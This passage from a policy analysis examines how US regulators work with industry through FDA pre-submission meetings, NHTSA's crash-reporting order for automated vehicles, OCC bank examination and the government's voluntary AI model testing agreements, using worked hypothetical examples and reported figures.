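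A company can bring outsiders to the meeting, and the FDA encourages it to invite insurers or officials from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, who will later decide whether to pay for the device. But the company chooses these guests, so they are a poor substitute for the independent public-interest group that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to include.

### Generative AI and the move to public questions

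If the CT company's next product used generative AI to draft the radiologist's whole report, its questions about test data would become much harder, because the software could write too many different reports for any test set to cover. Every company with a similar product would face the same difficulty. If each took it to the FDA in a separate Pre-Sub, officials could end up settling general policy in private, one company at a time.

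In August 2026 the FDA asked the public about some of these questions in a discussion paper. The paper suggests assessing generative AI devices by their competency, an approach that Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) compares to evaluating physicians. A device would first be tested on benchmarks outside the clinic, and its performance would then be confirmed in clinical use. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the FDA would assess the finished product that doctors or patients use, not only the general-purpose model underneath it. For the CT company, a general-purpose model's good scores on medical exams might therefore not be enough.

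The FDA's public paper contains 26 questions, which FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* groups under risk, evaluation before sale, monitoring after sale, AI agents and "foundation model device master files". A supplier gives the FDA a master file in confidence so that a device maker can rely on information it isn't allowed to see. Master files for foundation models could become another private channel between the agency and the developers of general-purpose AI models.

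Anyone could comment on the discussion paper until 19 October. The FDA had also held public advisory committee meetings on generative AI devices in November 2024 and November 2025. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), many people expected draft guidance next, but the agency issued a discussion paper, which commits it to less. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* proposes no policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. According to FDA Law Blog, some of the ideas for monitoring devices after sale might require new powers, while the ideas for evaluating them before sale appear to fit existing processes.

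This is close to the inquiry Brito recommended. In the meantime, a company that wants to file next spring still has to ask privately what evidence it needs.

### Who negotiates the fees and targets

Device makers pay fees to the FDA when they register their factories and apply to sell products. In return, the agency commits to targets, including for how quickly it answers Pre-Submissions (requests for feedback before an application). Congress renews the arrangement every five years, and the current one expires on 30 September 2027.

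The law requires the FDA to negotiate the terms with industry. Between October 2025 and March 2026, it negotiated with two trade groups, the Advanced Medical Technology Association and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, and held separate monthly consultations with patient and consumer groups, health professionals and academics. The FDA published the draft terms in July (Federal Register, 2026) and took comments for 30 days. It posts minutes of both sets of meetings, which makes these negotiations far more visible than the Pre-Subs they govern. The final terms are due in Congress by 15 January 2027.

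Industry has more influence than patients because companies negotiate what the FDA will do with their money, while patient groups are consulted about it. Under the draft, industry would also give the FDA an annual ranked list of topics on which reviewers should be more consistent. This influence could plausibly lead to capture, but it doesn't show that capture has occurred. Patients also benefit from prompt reviews, and Congress can reject the deal. A more specific worry is that the main Pre-Sub target measures only how fast the FDA replies, and no negotiated target measures whether its advice was right.

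Under the draft, companies would pay $2,000 for certain initial Pre-Sub requests, which are now free, and get the money back as a credit when they apply to sell the device. The FDA would answer narrow follow-up questions within 45 days instead of 70. Philip Desjardins, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, hopes the fee will lead companies to ask more focused questions but expects it to affect small companies most, as Al-Faruque reported in *Industry to benefit from focused follow-ups, major deficiency letters in MDUFA VI* (2026). He also points out that industry already pays for Pre-Subs through its other fees.

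### The agency's figures

The FDA's device centre has answered nearly all Pre-Subs on time, even as the number of requests has grown. Each fiscal year begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year of request | Pre-Subs received | Answered on time | Average days to written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3,843 | 98.8% | 62.2 |
| 2024 | 4,140 | 98.7% | 62.3 |
| 2025 | 4,431 | 97.5% | 61.9 |
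| 2026, to 30 June | 3,421 | 96.9% | 61.7 |

The FDA now aims to answer 90% of requests on time. In 2023 and 2024, the target was lower if the agency received many requests that year. The radiology office, which would probably handle the CT software, answered 326 of its 328 requests from 2025 on time.

The deadline seems to determine how quickly the FDA answers. At least a fifth of the answers to 2025 requests came between days 67 and 70, and one took 307 days. Kelliann Payne, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells Cadwalader, told Al-Faruque that some companies may need up to seven Pre-Subs. Seven in a row, at 62 days each, would mean waiting more than 14 months for answers.

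The FDA lost thousands of employees to cuts in 2025. It is unclear how many the device centre lost. MedTech Dive filed a FOIA request for the centre's headcount at the end of that fiscal year but did not get a number. The overall Pre-Sub figures barely changed, but results varied by office. The cardiovascular office's on-time share fell from 97.8% for 2023 requests to 91.4% so far for 2026 requests, while the office for laboratory tests got faster.

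These figures can't show whether the answers became less useful, because a thin reply on day 70 counts the same as a thorough one. Desjardins told Al-Faruque that the FDA's letters about major deficiencies in applications had become less detailed over the previous year and a half, although the agency was still largely meeting its targets. This is one lawyer's impression of a later stage than the Pre-Sub, but it is what one would expect if overstretched staff prioritized the work that the agency counts. 510(k) clearances also took longer in the first half of 2026 than in 2025, averaging about 156 days, according to a report by the investment bank BTIG that MedTech Dive cites. The cuts may be part of the reason, but a change in the mix of devices could also lengthen the average.

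The draft MDUFA VI fee agreement drops the current agreement's hiring targets and would instead have the FDA disclose twice a year how many people work in each office of its device centre. Medical technology groups broadly support the deal but still worry about holding the agency to account on hiring, according to MichBio's *Stakeholders Generally Back Draft MDUFA VI Letter Despite Concerns*.

### Whether early meetings speed up approval

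The FDA believes that early contact may improve applications and shorten reviews. This is plausible, since a company that learns before its study that the plan is missing a hospital avoids repeating the study. But the Pre-Sub figures measure only how fast the FDA answers, not how fast it later clears the devices.

Comparing devices that had a Pre-Sub with those that didn't would not settle the matter, because companies choose whether to ask. Those with unusual devices have more reason to do so, and unusual devices take longer to review. Suppose that a Pre-Sub shortens every review by exactly 20 days, and that most makers of novel devices ask for one while most makers of simple devices don't:

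| | With a Pre-Sub | Without a Pre-Sub |
|---|---|---|
| Simple devices | 20 devices, 100 days each | 80 devices, 120 days each |
| Novel devices | 80 devices, 200 days each | 20 devices, 220 days each |
| Average of all devices | 180 days | 140 days |

In this invented example, devices with a Pre-Sub take 40 days longer on average, although the Pre-Sub helped every one of them. Bias could also make the Pre-Sub look more helpful than it is. Well-organised companies may be more likely to ask for one, and their applications may go through faster because they are better prepared.

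Companies that receive discouraging advice may never apply, which removes some weak devices from the comparison. The wait for the FDA's answer also comes before the review clock starts. A Pre-Sub that takes 62 days and shortens review by 20 days gets a device to market sooner only if the company uses the wait productively or avoids a bigger mistake, such as a failed study.

A better test would compare similar devices from similar companies, but the records needed for that may be incomplete. Companies are supposed to name earlier Pre-Subs in the cover letter of their application. If they forget, the FDA's records don't link the Pre-Sub to the application, and the device may drop out of any later analysis. The proposed $2,000 fee could help researchers if it deters some small companies for reasons unrelated to the quality of their devices. But the faster 45-day answers are due to start at about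 the same time, which would make the effects of the two changes hard to separate.

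## NHTSA's standing order on automated-vehicle crashes: the text and the data

Carmakers don't need NHTSA's approval to sell a car, so the agency has to find out quickly when something goes wrong on the road. It used to rely partly on "early warning" reports, which manufacturers file every quarter. Those reports cover a death only if somebody has already blamed a defect, and they don't identify vehicles with automated driving, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. NHTSA issued the Standing General Order to fill those gaps.

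The statute behind the order lets NHTSA require any person to file reports or answer questions, but the order binds only the companies that NHTSA names and serves with a copy. It bound 108 companies in June 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), and 106 in May 2026. The first list, attached to NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), includes carmakers such as Ford, the robotaxi operator Waymo, and suppliers such as the chipmaker Nvidia, because the law treats automated driving systems as vehicle equipment. Car owners and dealers have no duty to report. NHTSA has also told a few listed companies that they can stop reporting because they are not currently doing work that the order covers.

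The order applies to two kinds of technology, defined by the automation levels of the engineering body SAE International. Level 2 driver assistance can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must watch the road throughout. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) does all the driving, at least in some conditions. At Level 3 a person must be ready to take over when the system signals, while Level 4 requires no one to be ready as long as the vehicle stays within the conditions it was designed for. The order classifies a prototype by the level of automation its developer intends it to reach, so a test car meant to drive itself counts as automated even with a safety driver on board.

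### What a company must report

The version in force since 16 June 2025 covers crashes on public roads in the United States in which the system was running at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash. For both technologies, a company must report the crash if somebody died or went to hospital, if an air bag deployed in any vehicle, or if a vehicle struck a "vulnerable road user", such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated driving systems, it must also report the crash if any vehicle involved had to be towed away.

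The company must report the crash within five calendar days of learning of it. A news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit counts as notice, so the company can't wait until it has verified the facts.

Companies must also report less serious crashes of automated driving systems if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, they must report a crash only if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or if it struck another vehicle or an object. These reports are due by the 15th of the month after the company learns of the crash.

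Suppose a driver using Level 2 assistance on a highway brakes, which switches the system off, and hits a truck eight seconds later. Her air bag deploys, but nobody goes to hospital. The crash is still reportable because the system was on within the 30 seconds before impact. The carmaker receives a signal from the car on Monday 2 March 2026, so its report is due by Saturday 7 March. If the air bag had not deployed and the car had only needed a tow, the company would not have had to report the crash.

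If a driverless taxi pulls away from the kerb and scrapes a parked car, causing $600 of damage, the operator must report the crash because its vehicle struck another one. An operator that learns of the crash on 2 March has until 15 April to report it. The operator would not have to report the same damage if another driver had scraped the taxi while it was stationary.

Neither report would establish that the automation caused the crash. The company fills in the form itself and writes the narrative of what happened. It must update the report if it later receives materially new information on certain points, such as the severity of an injury, but it has no duty to look for that information. The penalty for incomplete reports became important after Cruise, a robotaxi company, filed such reports about a 2023 crash.

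### What the amendments changed

The first amendment, in August 2021, left the substance alone. The other two changed what companies must report and how soon:

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital treatment | 1 day, update on day 10 | 1 day, update on day 10 | 5 days |
| Air bag deployment only | 1 day, update on day 10 | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow-away only, automated system | 1 day, update on day 10 | 5 days | 5 days |
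| Tow-away only, Level 2 | 1 day, update on day 10 | 5 days | No report |
| Minor crash, automated system | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, with the damage test |
| Month without crashes | Report required | Report required | No report |
| Maximum penalty per violation per day | $22,992 | $26,315 | $27,874 |

Starting ten days after NHTSA served them with the original order, companies had to report any crash they learned of, so the United States had a national reporting system for automated vehicles within weeks. Notice-and-comment rulemaking would almost certainly have taken longer.

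NHTSA corrected the order through later amendments as it gained experience. The 2021 text did not define when a system was "engaged". NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) defined the term to include failed attempts to switch the system on, which made it harder for a company to argue that a confused handover between driver and car fell outside the order. But it also gave companies more time to report air bag deployments and tow-aways.

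The 2025 amendment mostly loosened the order. Besides dropping Level 2 tow-aways, it narrowed the category of crashes that involve pedestrians and cyclists. Under the 2023 text, a company had one day to report a crash in which a pedestrian had allegedly influenced the driving, even if no vehicle touched the pedestrian. Now, if a car using Level 2 assistance swerves around a pedestrian and hits a lamp post, its maker must report the crash only if someone dies or goes to hospital, or an air bag deploys. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), by the law firm Sidley, called the amendment and the other changes announced that day, including one on exemptions, "slightly deregulatory". Some had speculated that the new administration would repeal the order altogether.

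NHTSA replaced the one-day deadline after companies complained that it required them to keep staff on call at weekends and on holidays. The agency accepted this partly because its own follow-up often took several days, and partly because most companies already contacted it directly, outside the reporting system, as soon as they learned of a particularly noteworthy crash. This informal contact had made the formal deadline less important to the agency. However, the order doesn't require such contact, and the public crash data don't include it.

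NHTSA probably lost little information from some of the other cuts. Two companies often had to report the same crash, which sometimes confused officials, and NHTSA now generally requires only one report. The agency estimates that reporting takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the previous version of the order.

It is harder to judge whether the cuts removed useful information. NHTSA says it kept the kinds of report that had most informed its investigations, but it cites its experience and gives no figures. Companies asked for a longer deadline and got one, but that does not prove capture under Carpenter and Moss's standard. Better evidence would be a count of past investigations that began with a Level 2 tow-away or another crash that companies no longer have to report.

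The lists of companies also suggest that people may have moved between NHTSA and the industry. In 2021 the general counsel of Motional, a developer of driverless cars, had the same name as the NHTSA chief counsel who signed the 2025 amendment. An NHTSA lawyer who took questions about the original order shares a name with a lawyer at Ford on the 2025 list. If these are the same people, one moved from industry to NHTSA and the other from NHTSA to industry, but this alone is not evidence that either move influenced the order.

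### The 2026 renewal and the planned rule

The third amended order runs for three years, until April 2028. The reporting form's approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act has a separate term. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) first approved the form for six months, after NHTSA requested emergency review, and in March 2023 approved it for three years.

On 4 March 2026 NHTSA asked for an extension of a "currently approved" form. By 26 May it was asking OMB to reinstate a "previously approved" one, which suggests the approval had lapsed in between. The Paperwork Reduction Act generally excuses people from answering a federal form without a valid approval number, so a company that missed a report during any gap could argue that NHTSA had no right to penalise it. NHTSA gave the public until late June to send OMB comments on the renewal.

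The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the main trade group for carmakers, opposed renewing the order as it stands and argued that a system covering most new vehicles should go through notice and comment. By the 2025 model year, buyers could get Level 2 steering assistance in roughly half of new vehicles. This is a good argument for a rule, and Wu's theory supports it, since he wants agencies to replace informal methods as an industry settles. The Alliance also asked NHTSA to stop collecting Level 2 reports entirely, but its argument gives weaker support for that request. The agency replied that those reports had informed numerous investigations.

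The Alliance also wanted to shorten the window from 30 seconds to five, as in European rules. With a five-second window, the carmaker in the highway example would not have to report the crash, because the driver braked eight seconds before the impact. NHTSA kept the 30 seconds to allow for handovers and drivers who are confused about who is in control. It added that a large change could make reports hard to compare with earlier ones, but it will reconsider the window when it writes the permanent rule.

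The Alliance objected that NHTSA's estimate of the reporting burden counts only the crashes that companies report, while manufacturers have to check every crash they hear about. Its members had sent the agency an average of about 18,000 injury, death and property damage claims and notices a year between 2018 and 2022, though many had nothing to do with driver assistance. NHTSA stood by its estimate of two hours per report. That figure seems to leave out much of the time spent screening crashes, but the Alliance did not offer its own total.

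Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, supported renewing the order but wanted companies to disclose more. Its *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objected that companies have to report only the crashes they learn about. Its example was BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but doesn't regulate carmakers, found that Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from social media two weeks afterwards. Ford learned of another, in Philadelphia, when the board's investigators contacted it a month after the crash. Ford had a programme through which its cars sent data for evaluating BlueCruise, but had not designed it to transmit crash data.

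These cases weaken NHTSA's argument that companies will call about serious crashes, since a company can't call about a crash it doesn't know about. Consumer Reports proposed requiring any manufacturer technically able to monitor its vehicles to identify and report crashes. That would help with cars like Ford's, but it could discourage companies from building the capability. Requiring every car with Level 2 assistance to record and transmit crash data would avoid that problem, though NHTSA would probably need a vehicle standard to do so.

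The permanent rule could settle some of these disputes. According to the law firm Honigman, NHTSA had earlier planned to publish a proposal in November, before the 2023 version of the order expired. The agency was then considering requiring companies to report how many vehicles they had deployed and how many miles those vehicles had driven. In May 2026 it was still only planning the rule.

### What the public data contain

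NHTSA publishes the reports as spreadsheets and updates them monthly. One file covers automated driving systems, another covers Level 2 systems, and a third covers crashes where the company did not report which kind of system was running. They include the company, the make and model, the month, the type of road and what the vehicle hit. NHTSA removes the exact date and the last six digits of the vehicle identification number to protect privacy.

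NHTSA expects about 9,574 reports a year: 3,704 first reports of Level 2 crashes, 5,425 first reports of crashes involving automated driving systems, and 445 updates. It found that the Level 2 forecast matched what it had been receiving. Because some reports are updates, anyone who counts every row as a crash will count some crashes twice. An identifier links reports of the same crash, but it can fail when a company omits or mistypes the vehicle's number. Under earlier versions of the order, some companies also confused Level 2 systems with automated driving systems.

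Companies may claim only three items as confidential business information: the name of the automation version, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. To withhold part of a narrative, a company brackets the words and sends NHTSA a request with its reasons. NHTSA immediately treats the words as confidential and continues to do so until its chief counsel rules on the request.

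The narrative is often the most useful part for outsiders. A spreadsheet entry might record that a car hit a cyclist at an intersection, but only the narrative would show that the car had turned across the cyclist's path. Consumer Reports argued that companies should rarely be allowed to keep details of public-road crashes confidential. NHTSA replied that federal law bars it from releasing confidential information even to state governments, and that it would keep reviewing what it could publish.

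**Why raw counts can't rank companies.** The order doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles drive, so a large fleet can look dangerous simply because it is large. Mileage alone would not solve the problem, because companies also differ in how many of their crashes they find out about. Suppose two carmakers sell Level 2 systems:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system on | 50 million | 10 million |
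| Crashes serious enough to report | 100 | 40 |
| Share the company learns about | 90% | 25% |
| Crashes in the public data | 90 | 10 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 2.0 | 4.0 |

In this invented example, B's system crashes twice as often per mile as A's, but A has nine times as many reported crashes and looks worse even after adjusting for mileage. B's cars send little data back, so B never hears about most of its crashes. A fair comparison would also have to allow for where people use the systems, since a mile on an empty highway is easier than a mile in a city centre.

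Mileage data would be more useful for robotaxis because fleet operators usually know about their own crashes. In 2026, NHTSA declined to add mileage to the order, explaining that the order is an early-warning system and was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. Officials can request mileage during an investigation, but outsiders can't. The Alliance cited the missing mileage as a reason to doubt the data but did not include mileage reporting in its recommended changes.

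The data are more useful for NHTSA's own purpose, because a single report can prompt an investigation. The agency estimates that three-quarters of the reports take an analyst about 15 minutes each and the rest take two hours each. It also checks police reports, news stories and owners' complaints for crashes that companies did not report. Some commenters wanted independent verification of the reports, but NHTSA replied that this would delay information it needs while the evidence is fresh.

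### Recalls, information requests and exemptions

NHTSA used to rely less on reports and negotiation. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), by the law professor Jerry Mashaw and the lawyer David Harfst, traces the change. Congress set up federal vehicle safety regulation in 1966 expecting rules that would force manufacturers to develop safer technology. After courts overturned some early rules, including parts of a standard for air bags and a brake standard for trucks, the agency shifted its effort towards recalls, which were easier to defend in court. Many of its later rules required technology that manufacturers were already installing. With automated vehicles, it turned to guidance and cooperation.

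The standing order only partly fits this history. Unlike the earlier guidance, it is compulsory, but it requires companies to supply information, not to build cars in a particular way. The response to a worrying report still depends largely on negotiation.

Officials usually begin by asking the company for more information. They can make the request compulsory under the same statute that supports the standing order, but they can also negotiate over timing, as they did when they gave Tesla another 30 days to answer questions about the Cybercab. If NHTSA finds a safety defect, it can order a recall, but the company can contest that order in court. Both sides therefore have reason to agree on a recall that the company formally starts.

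NHTSA negotiated Tesla's December 2023 recall of about two million cars without a court case. The agency had spent more than two years investigating crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, and officials met the company several times that autumn. Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis, but it agreed to a software update with more warnings for inattentive drivers to resolve the investigation. The following April, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate, partly because cars that had received it had crashed. The recall documents are public, so outsiders could at least learn what Tesla had agreed to do and compare it with later crashes.

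Companies also approach NHTSA when a vehicle doesn't meet a federal standard, for example because it has no brake pedal. Some established manufacturers can test such vehicles without an exemption if they agree not to sell them. A company that wants to run a commercial service can petition for a temporary exemption under Part 555. One ground for an exemption is that a new safety feature makes the vehicle at least as safe as the standard would. The statute requires NHTSA to give the public notice of the petition and a chance to comment.

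A simpler exemption, under Part 591, covers research and demonstrations. It used to be available only for imported vehicles, and NHTSA had granted it to several hundred automated ones. On 24 April 2025, the day NHTSA amended the standing order, its chief counsel announced in a letter that American-built vehicles could now also qualify for non-commercial purposes. NHTSA made the change without a rulemaking, and it removed a disadvantage for domestic developers. Sidley noted that no specific regulation covered the extension, although the letter cited a statute that lets the government set its own terms for such exemptions.

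NHTSA also proposed a more structured form of cooperation, a voluntary programme called AV STEP for companies that make or operate automated vehicles. It withdrew the proposal in 2026, Crowell & Moring reported.

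## Bank examination and AI testing agreements: what the documents provide

Large US banks deal with their supervisors all year round. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury Department, oversees 986 national banks and similar institutions. According to PolicyRisk, its examiners work permanently on site at national banks with at least $100 billion in assets. Smaller banks get a full examination every 12 to 18 months. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, supervises about 2,700 state-chartered institutions. The Federal Reserve supervises some state banks and the companies that own banks.

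Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and give it an overall rating. Bankers call these the CAMELS ratings, after the initials. Examiners share the ratings with the bank but not with the public. A poor rating can limit the bank's holding company, which can enter some lines of business and get quicker decisions on its applications only if its banks count as "well managed", as Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) explains.

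### A weak credit model under examination

Suppose a national bank with $60 billion in assets uses a machine-learning model to decide who gets a personal loan. The bank has lent $8 billion this way and expects to lose 3% of it a year, or $240 million. The team that built the model also tested it, using only data from years of low unemployment. An examiner calculates that losses could reach 8% in a recession, or $640 million, which is $400 million more than the bank expects.

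The examiner would once have consulted guidance on model risk from 2011, which the three agencies replaced in April 2026. The new text, in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), still recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. It also recommends comparing a model's predictions with what later happened. The bank has fallen short on at least the first point, but the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and examiners won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Regulations from 2021 had already established this for supervisory guidance in general.

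The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional machine-learning models like this one but leaves out generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them too new and fast-moving. If the bank used a language model to write its credit assessments, it would have to work out suitable controls itself. The agencies also withdrew a 1997 OCC guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

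To make the bank change anything, then, the examiner has to show a danger to its finances or a violation of law. The OCC's main options are these:

| Step | What the OCC generally needs to find | Must the bank act? | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | A weakness too minor for an MRA | No | No |
| Matter requiring attention (MRA) | Imprudent conduct that has caused, or "could reasonably be expected to" cause, material financial harm; or a substantive violation of banking law | Yes | No |
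| Memorandum of understanding | A financial MRA that the bank failed to correct in time | Yes | No |
| Cease-and-desist order | Imprudent conduct that has caused, or is "likely" to cause, material financial harm; a substantive violation; or a breach of an earlier order | Yes, and a court can enforce it | Usually |

If the examiner thinks the extra $400 million would do little damage to a bank of this size, she can make only a **supervisory observation**. She sends it to executives in writing and must state that they don't have to act on it. She can't ask for a plan, track what the bank does, or turn the observation into an MRA just because the bank ignored it. She can, however, use the same facts to support a lower rating, which may worry a bank that needs to stay "well managed". Crowell & Moring therefore advises banks to keep tracking observations and to record why they acted on them or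 chose not to.

If an examiner judges the possible loss material, she can issue a matter requiring attention (MRA). Examiners apply a lower threshold for materiality to a large or complicated bank than to a small community bank. A recession has to be reasonably foreseeable, but it doesn't have to be the most probable outcome.

Under the OCC's manual for examiners, *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), each MRA covers a single concern and has five parts. In this case the concern would be that nobody independent had tested the model against a downturn. The cause would be that the bank let developers check their own work, and the consequence would be possible losses. The corrective action would be independent testing, plus whatever changes the results call for. The fifth part, the bank's commitment, gives a date and names the person responsible. The examiner must not prescribe the correction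 in detail or write "we recommend", because that phrase would make the correction sound optional.

If the bank's managers can't commit to a correction during the examination, they have 30 days from receiving the letter to do so. Examiners then normally check progress every quarter. When they decide whether the correction has worked, they must rely heavily on the bank's internal auditors, provided those auditors have checked it and have a satisfactory rating. Examiners must close the MRA as soon as the correction proves effective, without waiting to see if it lasts. If the bank let the independent testing lapse a year later, they could issue a new MRA marked "repeat".

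If the model discriminated in a way that systemically violated fair-lending law, the violation would be substantive, and an MRA for a violation doesn't require financial harm. But this bank has more than $10 billion in assets, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau oversees its compliance with most federal consumer law, including the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The OCC and FDIC don't issue MRAs for violations of those laws at banks that large.

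### When the bank does not comply

If the bank misses its deadline, the OCC can seek a **memorandum of understanding**, a written agreement in which the bank promises specific corrections. The OCC doesn't publish these agreements, and the bank generally may not reveal that one exists, according to the OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026). A bank listed on a stock exchange may have a separate legal duty to tell investors about its problems, but it must still follow the OCC's disclosure rules.

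The next step up is a **cease-and-desist order**. The OCC could issue the MRA because a recession was foreseeable, but to issue an order for an unsafe practice, as newly defined, it must find that material harm has already happened or is likely if the practice continues. Failing to correct an MRA is not in itself an unsafe practice under the new rule, and a memorandum of understanding is not the kind of written agreement whose breach would justify an order. A bank that refuses to correct the MRA might therefore keep lending with its untested model until losses started to rise.

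The OCC can get around this by using a separate statute, which lets it send the bank a notice of deficiency for failing to meet safety and soundness standards and require a plan to correct the failure. The manual mentions serious weaknesses in risk management at a large or complex bank as a possible reason for a notice, even where they wouldn't justify an MRA. If the bank doesn't submit a plan, or doesn't follow the one it submitted, the OCC can impose an order without the bank's agreement. This is probably the OCC's best option for the credit model, though it still has to start with a private notice.

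Once an order is in force, the OCC publishes it in most cases and lists it in a monthly news release. The OCC can fine the bank for breaching the order or ask a federal court to enforce it, and a wilful breach is grounds for taking the bank over. The OCC reserves the right to use any lawful measure at any time, without taking the steps in sequence, and it moves faster against large banks.

### Why the agencies narrowed their standards

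Until 2026 examiners had more freedom to act on poor controls alone. The OCC's previous enforcement manual, *PPM 5310-3* (2023), counted departures from sound governance and internal control among the "deficient practices" that banks had to correct. In October 2025 the OCC and FDIC proposed a rule to narrow their standards. Later that month the Federal Reserve told its staff to concentrate on material financial risks, in a memo that called the new priorities a "significant shift from past operating practices". The OCC and FDIC issued their final rule in August 2026, and it took effect on 2 November.

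Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has criticised MRAs about gaps in documentation and attendance at committee meetings, according to JD Supra's *Regulatory Realignment* (2026). The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, objects that MRAs "while informal, often operate as de facto mandates".

The OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) describes the 36 comments the agencies received on the proposed rule, without naming the commenters. One supporter argued that heavy use of MRAs had moved decisions from public rulemaking to private supervision of individual banks. This is close to Noah's complaint about governance by the back door. The rule only partly addresses that complaint, since examiners will still make private demands, though on fewer subjects. But the OCC has now published its MRA manual for the first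 time, so outsiders can at least read the standard that examiners apply.

Opponents of the rule argued that bad procedures are often an early sign of losses, so examiners who have to wait until they can connect a weakness to material harm may act too late. Some opponents also expected banks to raise profits by spending less on controls. The agencies replied that the argument about early signs didn't match their supervisory experience. Outsiders can't check this because the supervisory records are confidential.

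The agencies also argue that the new standard would have let examiners act on the risks that brought down Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. They may be right, since a rise in interest rates was foreseeable throughout 2022. But an examiner at the time would have had to persuade her superiors that she wasn't speculating, which is harder than making that case afterwards.

The OCC expects to issue fewer MRAs, which it thinks will save banks more than $100 million a year. It concedes that a narrower standard could delay the discovery of some risks and, in extreme cases, contribute to a bank's failure, but considers this unlikely.

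The Federal Reserve made similar changes without a rulemaking. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026), a memo to staff from two senior officials, limited safety-and-soundness MRAs to problems that have caused significant harm or create "a significant probability of significant harm". Enforcement for an unsafe practice requires "abnormal" probability and harm, which the memo defines as substantially higher than significant. Examiners must also estimate both in good faith. The OCC and FDIC decided against requiring numbers for such judgments because that would give "a false sense of precision". The Federal Reserve updated its statement again in September.

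Guynn and Williams also changed how examiners treat a bank that finds its own mistakes. If the bank in the example had belonged to the Federal Reserve's group, discovered the weak testing itself and promptly begun to fix it, examiners would presumably have made an observation instead of issuing an MRA. This lowers C in the earlier disclosure inequality, which is what a bank loses by telling the regulator. It should encourage banks to report problems, as long as examiners are still likely to find the ones that banks hide.

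That condition may be getting harder to meet. The same memo stopped "horizontal reviews", in which examiners compare several large banks on one subject, unless a senior official decides that the benefits of a particular review outweigh its costs. Such a review would be a good way to find out whether several banks had bought the same flawed credit model from one supplier.

The agencies also applied the new approach to old findings. In February, OCC head Jonathan Gould told bank chief executives that his staff were reviewing all outstanding MRAs that had not yet led to enforcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026). Federal Reserve supervisors closed or downgraded "a number of" their own MRAs, according to American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*. Because MRAs are secret, the public can't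 tell whether these findings concerned committee attendance or something more serious.

### The US agreements on AI testing

No US agency examines AI developers in this way. The federal government first agreed to test their models in August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute was to get access to each company's major new models before and after public release. It also planned joint research on safety risks and intended to work with its British counterpart to suggest improvements. The two developers signed these memoranda to begin the relationship, whereas a bank signs one with the OCC because it has failed to correct a problem.

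The government has since renegotiated both 2024 agreements. When it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, a spokesperson described the older partnerships as "ongoing" with "updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Like the 2024 agreements, the new ones cover joint research and testing before and after release. They also allow testing in classified settings, where officials can compare a model's answers with information they couldn't show the company.

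The stated purpose of the agreements has shifted somewhat since 2024, when the emphasis was on safety. NIST describes the 2026 agreements as reflecting the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. One aim is to help the government understand international competition in AI. A test designed to measure how far American models lead Chinese ones may not be the best test of whether a model is safe to release.

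The only follow-up to testing that NIST mentions is "voluntary product improvements". Its announcement describes no deadline for handing over a model, no duty to correct what testers find, and no penalty for withdrawing. Outsiders know the terms mostly from such announcements, so the agreements may contain obligations that have not been made public.

### Section 3 of the June 2026 order

President Trump signed the executive order on 2 June 2026 after declining to sign an earlier version on 21 May, when he told reporters that he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. The signed version added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult, according to BGR. The lead agencies are the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Commerce is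 only consulted, even though its testing center holds the agreements with developers.

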